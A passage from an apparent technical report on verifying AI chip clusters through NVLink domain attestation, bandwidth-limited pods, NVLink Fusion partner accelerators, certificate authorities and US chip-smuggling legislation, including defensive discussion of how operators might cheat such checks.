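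A practical objection is that GPUs fail, and if one chip in a set of 72 breaks, its replacement won't be on the list. The manufacturer could sign an updated list for each repair, but the operator could then enlarge the set by keeping the old chip running, so someone would have to check that it was out of use.

Fixed sets would also not affect the millions of chips already in data centres. Ansari rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings, which means there is no clear way to build it.

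Choosing the speed limit may be the hardest part. Ansari mentions that BIS has asked about a limit of 1 GB/s for communication outside a group of chips. If that limit applied to the whole group, it would slow the ordinary Llama training described above about 130-fold. But it is also 76 times the speed that Scher and Thiergart estimate low-communication training would need, so it could fail to constrain anyone willing to change training methods.

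### Limits on connections in an international agreement

Scher and Thiergart adapt the fixed-set idea for an agreement between countries that don't trust each other. They would put the limit in the network equipment instead of the chips, so it could apply to GPUs already in use. Chips would form "pods" with fast connections inside and a very slow connection to everything else. An operator could then run a finished model in each pod but couldn't practically train one across many pods.

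This works because text is tiny compared with gradients. Their calculation for a pod of 128 H100s and the Llama model gives these rates:

| Traffic in or out of the pod | Rate in one direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients, ordinary data-parallel training | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients, low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s |
| **Suggested limit** | **125 KB/s (1 Mb/s)** |
| Text to be processed during inference | 85 KB/s |

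The limit leaves enough room for the text but makes even low-communication training about 100 times slower. At that rate, a two-month run would take more than 16 years.

They also check pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds different layers of one model and passes intermediate results to the next. At 125 KB/s, a design chosen to suit the limit could process 12.5 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training of Llama. Even with the data compressed 100-fold, it would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training.

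With a limit this low, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, for instance once every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use that window to share gradients. But 48 hours is about 28,000 training steps at Meta's pace, and the experiments they review tested at most 500 steps between updates. An occasional window looks fairly safe on the evidence from 2024, though it would be the first thing to retest as methods improve.

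An NVL72 rack could serve as a pod, and a domain statement would then be much more useful. With the scale-out network almost shut off, an operator trying to cheat would look for another fast route between pods, and NVLink is the fastest available. Signed statements that every domain still had 72 GPUs would show that nobody had joined two racks over NVLink.

A domain statement would supply only half of the evidence, because it doesn't cover the rack's network cards. In one Vera Rubin rack, those cards have a combined rating about 115 million times the suggested limit. Scher and Thiergart rely on inspections and security cameras to confirm that the special network equipment is in place. They also suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radio links, because a connection only as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training.

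They rate the approach as highly feasible in under two years, which is very different from Ansari's rating for fixed sets. The two judgements are compatible because the approaches have different requirements. Network equipment and cameras need no new chip, but a country must let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Chips with fixed sets would be much harder to build but would need less access after installation.

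Equipment is also easy to replace, which helps if the rules change but means a country could leave the agreement and quickly restore its fast network.

The most serious objection is that some training methods look like inference. Developers increasingly have models generate large amounts of text and then train on the best of it. If generating text took up most of the computing, the pods could do that work within the limit, and only the final stage would need fast connections. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a shift could make interconnect limits ineffective. The limit would also block services that produce images or video, because these files are much larger than text.

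*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that five include restrictions on bandwidth or latency. One of the eight is by Aguirre, whose *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit how many can communicate in a cluster. None of the measures in the comparison uses NVLink switches to count GPUs.

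Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity would be the first part of an agreement to become unworkable. They consider satellite surveillance reliable only for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 80 GB200 racks.

### US chip bills and NVIDIA's fleet monitoring

US lawmakers are more concerned with where chips are than with how they connect. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, targets smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

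Accounts of the bill's requirements differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill would require the Commerce Department to put location checks in place. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepts some existing security practices instead. In December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described a bill that would make chipmakers track their advanced processors and report suspected diversion. None of these accounts mentions NVLink domains or partitions.

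The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The head of an AI safety advocacy group, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65%.

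A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A reward like this might be more useful than any signature for smuggled racks that send no reports.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States must use its free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it will let NVIDIA verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections, alongside physical checks after delivery. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed what happens to a company that refuses.

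According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence judges location from data the servers report and from communication delays. These reports don't mention domain size or partitions. NVIDIA could probably add both with little work, because software on a compute tray can already read a GPU's cluster UUID and clique ID. BIS would then have a rough map of NVLink domains at many overseas sites, years before any new chip could provide one. But the readings would come from machines the operator controls, and NVIDIA doesn't document a signature on either identifier.

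## What third-party chips on NVLink would change

Every GPU and switch chip described so far comes from NVIDIA. NVLink Fusion, a programme NVIDIA announced in May 2025, lets other companies connect their own chips to the same switches. The switch trays could provide evidence about chips that NVIDIA didn't make, but somebody would have to vouch for those chips.

### What NVLink Fusion opens

Fusion covers accelerators (chips built for AI calculations, including GPUs), CPUs and the rack itself. NVIDIA calls other companies' accelerators XPUs.

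For third-party accelerators, NVIDIA supplies a chiplet, a small die that the accelerator's maker packages next to its own compute die. The two connect through UCIe, an open standard for joining dies inside a package. According to NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025), everything specific to NVLink stays inside the chiplet, which runs NVIDIA firmware. The accelerator can read and write other accelerators' memory through the NVLink switches, as a GPU does.

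NVIDIA licenses the design of a separate link for CPUs, NVLink-C2C, which connects a CPU directly to the GPUs or accelerators beside it. This link bypasses the switch trays, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* points out that the CPU doesn't use the switched NVLink network. A rack with 72 NVIDIA GPUs and another company's CPUs would therefore still have 72 GPUs in its domain. The new CPU would matter mainly because software running on it might collect the GPUs' reports.

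Partners can also use NVIDIA's switch trays, copper backplane, power and cooling, in a rack design called MGX. NVIDIA says the current version connects up to 72 custom accelerators with 3.6 TB/s each, the same as a Vera Rubin GPU. In a later announcement, NVIDIA gave 3 TB/s per accelerator and didn't explain the difference. At 100 GB/s per link, each accelerator would have 36 links by the first figure and 30 by the second, so a verifier shouldn't assume that every partner's chip has as many links as a GPU.

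### What NVIDIA keeps

Early accounts of the licence differed. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* described a licence for the port designs. ServeTheHome reported that NVIDIA wasn't letting other companies build their own NVLink 5 ports and would supply only the chiplet. NVIDIA's slides from three months later support ServeTheHome's account, at least for accelerators.

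TrendForce's *NVIDIA Adds Samsung Foundry to NVLink Fusion Ecosystem for Custom Silicon Manufacturing* (2025), citing another news site, says that NVIDIA controls the link controller, the physical layer (the circuits that send signals over the cable) and licences to use the switches. The first two claims are credible for accelerators because NVIDIA designs the chiplet that contains those circuits. The claim about switch licences has weaker support. NVIDIA lists switches among the parts that partners can access, which is consistent with a licence requirement but doesn't confirm one.

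NVIDIA reportedly also controls the software that starts and configures the links. Tom's Hardware's *Alchip responds to report that Nvidia is reportedly keeping prized NVLink tech* (2025) relays this from DigiTimes, which cited a source at Alchip, a chip-design company in the NVLink Fusion programme. Alchip responded with a statement that praised the programme but didn't address the claim. NVIDIA's slides show NVIDIA firmware on the chiplet and an NVIDIA controller on the switch tray, so the report is probably right.

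When NVLink Fusion launched, a partner could replace the CPU or the GPU in a rack but not both. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025) quotes an NVIDIA director calling these two configurations "a starting point". By August 2025, NVIDIA was offering custom CPUs and custom accelerators together, according to mashdigi's *NVIDIA explains that NVLink Fusion is not limited to NVIDIA products* and NVIDIA itself. Tom's Hardware had reported in June that a system needed at least one NVIDIA product, but a switch counts as one, so any rack with NVLink switches would meet that requirement.

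In the designs NVIDIA has described, each link from a partner's accelerator has an NVIDIA chiplet at one end and an NVIDIA switch chip at the other. NVIDIA could in principle make both chips sign attestations, even if the partner's compute die didn't support attestation.

### Announced and deployed systems

No company is publicly known to be running its own accelerators on NVLink. The main plans as of early December 2026 are:

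| Chip | Company | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium4 | AWS | Accelerator | First systems due in the second half of 2027 |
| Raptor | d-Matrix | Accelerator for inference | Announced; no delivery date |
| Rebel R200 | Rebellions | Accelerator for inference | First systems due in 2028 |
| Monaka-X | Fujitsu | CPU | Planned for a Japanese supercomputer |
| Wafer Scale Engine | Cerebras | Accelerator | "Exploring" NVLink Fusion |

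AWS, the largest of these companies, announced in December 2025 that it was designing Trainium4 for sixth-generation NVLink. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the first systems. The d-Matrix plan dates from September 2026 (Holloway, *d-Matrix to use Nvidia NVLink Fusion tech in AI servers*, 2026). NVIDIA announced the Rebellions plan in November, with SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, as the first operator. Cerebras has committed only to exploring the technology.

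NVIDIA's list of partners makes the programme look further along than it is. The September 2026 version has 16 companies, but most of them make CPUs, design or manufacture chips for others, or sell components and design tools. Only AWS and d-Matrix are listed with a named accelerator of their own. NVIDIA's own Vera Rubin racks first shipped in volume in its third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Expands Partnerships to Boost AI Infrastructure Production*. A regulator checking NVLink domains today would find only NVIDIA GPUs.

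It also isn't certain that anyone will mix NVIDIA GPUs and other accelerators in one NVLink domain. d-Matrix plans a domain of only its own chips, in racks that work alongside NVIDIA's. NVIDIA advertises mixing the two kinds "in the same data center", which could mean separate racks. The Rebellions system comes closest to a mixed domain. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* reports that NVIDIA GPUs will process each prompt, R200 chips will generate the answer, and the two will communicate over NVLink Fusion.

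### Who certifies the other chip

When a regulator checks an NVIDIA GPU, the certificates lead back to the company that made the whole device. A partner's accelerator contains dies from at least two companies, and either could hold the signing key. NVIDIA's slides describe the chiplet's connections and firmware but don't mention a key or certificate for it. These are the main possibilities:

| Location of the signing key | What a valid report would show | What would remain unknown |
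|---|---|---|
| NVLink chiplet, certified by NVIDIA | A genuine NVLink chiplet responded | Which accelerator it belongs to |
| Compute die, certified by its maker | A genuine accelerator of a known model responded | Whether it is connected to NVLink |
| Both, with no connection between the keys | A genuine chiplet and a genuine accelerator responded | Whether they are in the same package |
| Both, with each report identifying the other die | The two are in the same package | Whether the package works as declared |

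The chiplet or the accelerator's compute die could also sign a list of its neighbours. The chiplet is better suited to this because it contains the NVLink ports, and the compute die would have to get the information from it first.

If the chiplet and the accelerator signed their reports with unconnected keys, an operator could carry out another version of the substitution attack by combining a chiplet's report from one rack with an accelerator's report from another. Both reports would be genuine. The two dies could prevent this by exchanging public keys when they start up and each including a hash of the other's key in its signed report. With the hash that NVIDIA's switch trays use, this would add 48 bytes to each report.

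AWS is a difficult case for a regulator because it designs Trainium4, would presumably issue the chip's certificates, and will run the chip in its own data centres. A regulator that doubts AWS would gain little from the chips' signatures, because AWS could certify a false key. A chiplet key certified by NVIDIA would be better evidence, even though it covers less of the accelerator.

AWS's certificates would be more useful in other companies' data centres, where the certifier and the operator would be different companies, as they are when a cloud company buys NVIDIA's GPUs. Amazon plans to sell Trainium systems for such data centres from late 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*.

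### A rack with 36 GPUs and 36 silent accelerators

A switch chip can detect a working link on one of its ports, but this doesn't prove what is at the other end. An NVLink chiplet could be connected to a finished accelerator, an early sample or a chip with half its circuits turned off.

Suppose a rack with the GB300's 18 switch chips holds 36 NVIDIA GPUs and 36 accelerators from another company. Assume that every device has 18 links, one to each switch chip. The GPUs and switch chips sign lists of their ports, as in the proposed link check, but the accelerators sign nothing. The verifier receives:

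- from the GPUs: 36 × 18 = 648 entries
- from the switch chips: 18 × 72 = 1,296 entries

Each GPU entry matches one switch entry, so the verifier accepts 648 links. The other 648 of the rack's 1,296 links have only a switch entry.

| Devices on the switches | Signed entries | Links confirmed from both ends | Links reported from one end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 2,592 | 1,296 | 0 | 72 accelerators |
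| 36 GPUs and 36 silent accelerators | 1,944 | 648 | 648 | At least 36, with 36 more listed |
| 72 silent accelerators | 1,296 | 0 | 1,296 | None confirmed, with 72 listed |

The last row may be the most realistic, since d-Matrix plans a domain with only its own chips. If those chips didn't sign neighbour lists, the verifier couldn't confirm any link from both ends. A rack with NVLink 6 probably has 2,592 links, so the totals would double but the proportions would stay the same.

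The mixed rack produces the same numbers as a rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs in which the operator has stopped half from reporting. The verifier can't tell a chip that is unable to sign from one that the operator has stopped from reporting. An operator could therefore falsely declare 36 unreported GPUs as another company's accelerators.

An inspector could settle the question by opening a tray. NVIDIA could make remote checks possible by having each switch chip record whether a port leads to a GPU or a Fusion chiplet. Better still, the chiplet could sign its own list of ports, which would provide evidence from both ends of all 1,296 links without the partner's help.

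Evidence from the switches alone still gives the verifier an upper limit on the number of devices in a domain, because it covers every switch port. That might be enough for a rule that caps this number, but not for one that depends on what the devices can do.

### Counting unlike accelerators

The number of occupied ports gives the number of GPUs only because every GPU has the same number of links. The 648 unconfirmed links in the mixed rack could belong to 36 accelerators with 18 links each or 18 accelerators with 36 each. A verifier could count the accelerators by their device identifiers if each had exactly one. But an accelerator with two NVLink chiplets might have two, so the verifier could count it twice.

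A correct count can still be misleading, because the chips differ in performance. Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* estimates that a Trainium4 chip will have 50% to 71% of a Rubin GPU's peak computing performance but 1.27 times its memory bandwidth. Head Topics is a news aggregator, and its estimates assume that AWS's targets apply to each chip, so they're only good enough for an illustration. On those figures, 72 Trainium4 chips would equal:

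- 36 to 51 Rubin GPUs by peak computing performance
- 91 Rubin GPUs by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model generates text.

A regulator could handle this by multiplying the number of chips of each type by a rating for that type and adding the results:

total = *n*₁ × *r*₁ + *n*₂ × *r*₂ + …

If a Rubin GPU has a rating of 1, a domain of 36 Rubin GPUs and 36 Trainium4 chips has a total rating of 54 to 62 by computing performance, 82 by memory bandwidth, and 72 by number of chips. A legal limit of 70 would therefore permit this domain by computing performance but forbid it by either of the other measures.

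US export rules already rate chips by total processing performance, so a regulator could use that scale. But it would need to know the model of each chip, and in the mixed rack it would have to rely on the operator to report the models of half of them.

A rack's exterior won't show the chip model either. NVIDIA promotes MGX partly on the grounds that GPU systems and partners' systems share the same rack design, cooling, power delivery and management, so an operator can change the mix as its needs change. A regulator that recorded a rack's chips at installation would need to check them again after any refit.

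NVIDIA's plans would make these differences larger. Its product page lists a future roadmap with domains of up to 1,152 GPUs, 16 times the size of an NVL72. The page doesn't specify whether that figure counts packages or dies.

### Who runs the fabric manager

NVIDIA writes the fabric manager for its own racks, and the operator administers it. The same arrangement seems likely for partners' racks. NVIDIA's slides on Fusion show its usual switch operating system and NMX-Controller on the switch trays, including the global fabric manager and subnet manager, but they don't show who has the administrator's login.

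The reports that NVIDIA controls the link software are about who writes and licenses it, not who administers it.

AWS's plans suggest it will keep this control. NVIDIA says AWS will use Trainium4 with its own CPUs, network adapters and Nitro System, the hardware and software it uses to run and isolate customers' virtual machines. In August 2026 the two companies also agreed to integrate NVIDIA's platform with Nitro for security and reliability, according to IT-Online's *AWS and Nvidia to deliver 2m more GPUs and AI infrastructure* (2026). Neither source states who will administer the switch trays, but AWS seems unlikely to give NVIDIA that role in its own data centres.

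AWS would then design the accelerators, certify them and manage the switches used to count them. It would also write the accelerator's driver, which NVIDIA's software diagram shows as a separate component next to the NVIDIA library that connects it to NVLink. With GPUs, the regulator can at least rely on the chipmaker and the operator being different companies.

Partitions would also depend on the partner's chip, because isolation relies partly on the addresses each accelerator receives. According to the slides, partners can extend the address software for their own accelerators. The switches could still block traffic by themselves, so a regulator that distrusted a partner's driver could use signed routes from the switch chips instead.

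A customer that buys a d-Matrix rack or a Trainium system would probably run the controller itself, much like a cloud company with an NVL72, but two companies would supply the firmware and its updates.

### More chips on record, more companies to trust

NVLink Fusion could make switch evidence more useful by extending it to racks of other companies' chips. AWS's Trainium4 racks could contain the same switch chips as NVIDIA's racks, with the same firmware measurements and NVIDIA certificates, so a regulator could use one verification program for both. Without Fusion, a regulator's checks for NVLink domains would not work on a rack of AWS chips.

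Third-party chips could also reduce the dependence on NVIDIA, which today makes and certifies both ends of every link. If a partner's accelerator signed its own neighbour list with a key that NVIDIA had never held, faking a link would require false evidence from two companies. This benefit would be smaller if the accelerator copied the list from NVIDIA's chiplet, because the partner's signature would then show only that its chip had received the list.

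On the other side, every new certificate authority (a company whose certificates the verifier accepts) is one more that can fail. Suppose each authority has a 1% chance of losing control of its key in a given year, independently of the others. With one authority the chance of a failure is 1%. With five, it's:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

A verifier can limit the damage by trusting each authority only for its own products. Someone with a stolen AWS key could then fake Trainium chips but not NVIDIA GPUs or switch chips. The switch chips' lists would also limit how many fake accelerators an operator could claim, because each one would need real ports.

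A smaller chipmaker making its first rack-scale product may not have certificate services and expected values ready, and may stop maintaining them while customers still use the chips.

Fusion would probably improve evidence of how many devices the switches join but weaken evidence of what those devices are. If NVIDIA gave the chiplet a key and a signed port list, a partner's rack could offer nearly the same evidence of domain size as an NVL72. If the chiplet has neither, the only evidence of the size of a domain with only partners' chips would come from the switches.

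### What common standards would solve

A verifier for a mixed rack would need to request, read and judge reports from several companies' chips. Three standards would help with different parts of this:

| Standard | What it would make common | What each company would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | The messages for requesting certificates and measurements | What goes into the manufacturer's own data field |
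| Caliptra | The design of the root of trust inside the chip | Which keys to certify and which firmware to approve |
| CoRIM | The format for publishing expected measurements | The values themselves |

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022. Outsiders can inspect the circuit design and firmware, so a regulator could have one design audited instead of a different secret design for each chip. But the audit wouldn't prove that a particular chip contains the published circuits, and each manufacturer would still issue its own certificates.

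With all three standards in place, a regulator could check the rack of 36 GPUs and 36 other accelerators like this:

1. Send one fresh nonce to all 72 accelerators and 18 switch chips.
2. Check the GPUs, switch chips and any chiplet keys against NVIDIA's certificates, and the other accelerators against their maker's.
3. Reject any certificate for a type of device that its issuer doesn't make.
4. Compare the measurements with the expected values from each company.
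5. Confirm that each accelerator's report identifies the chiplet in its own package.
6. Match the two ends of every link.

The three standards cover most of steps 1 to 4, but none of them defines a common format for listing a device's neighbours, which steps 5 and 6 need. Hopper GPUs put their neighbour list in the field that SPDM leaves to the manufacturer. If AWS used the same field with a different layout, a verifier would receive two valid lists that it couldn't match.

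NVIDIA is in the best position to define a common format because its switches and chiplets are at both ends of the links. A partner would still want a say, since a permanent identifier for each chip could reveal how many of its own chips the partner has sold.

### Accelerators outside NVLink

Many accelerators will never appear in an NVLink record because they use other interconnects. UALink, an open standard from a group of NVIDIA's competitors and customers, also connects accelerators within a rack. The Next Platform calculated that four UALink connections would provide about 800 GB/s, close to the 900 GB/s of an H100's NVLink. Broadcom and Arista are working on a version of Ethernet for the same purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung joins Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program to produce custom AI chips*. Google connects its TPU accelerators with its own technology and has begun selling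 complete TPU systems to other companies.

Even Trainium4 may not always use NVLink. Head Topics says AWS will use both UALink and NVLink Fusion, but doesn't explain where it would use each. In *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments*, ServeTheHome had expected AWS to choose NVLink over Ethernet-based switches inside the rack, because using both for the same job would be odd. If AWS does build some Trainium4 racks with each technology, the NVLink record could include only some of those racks, even though their chips are identical.
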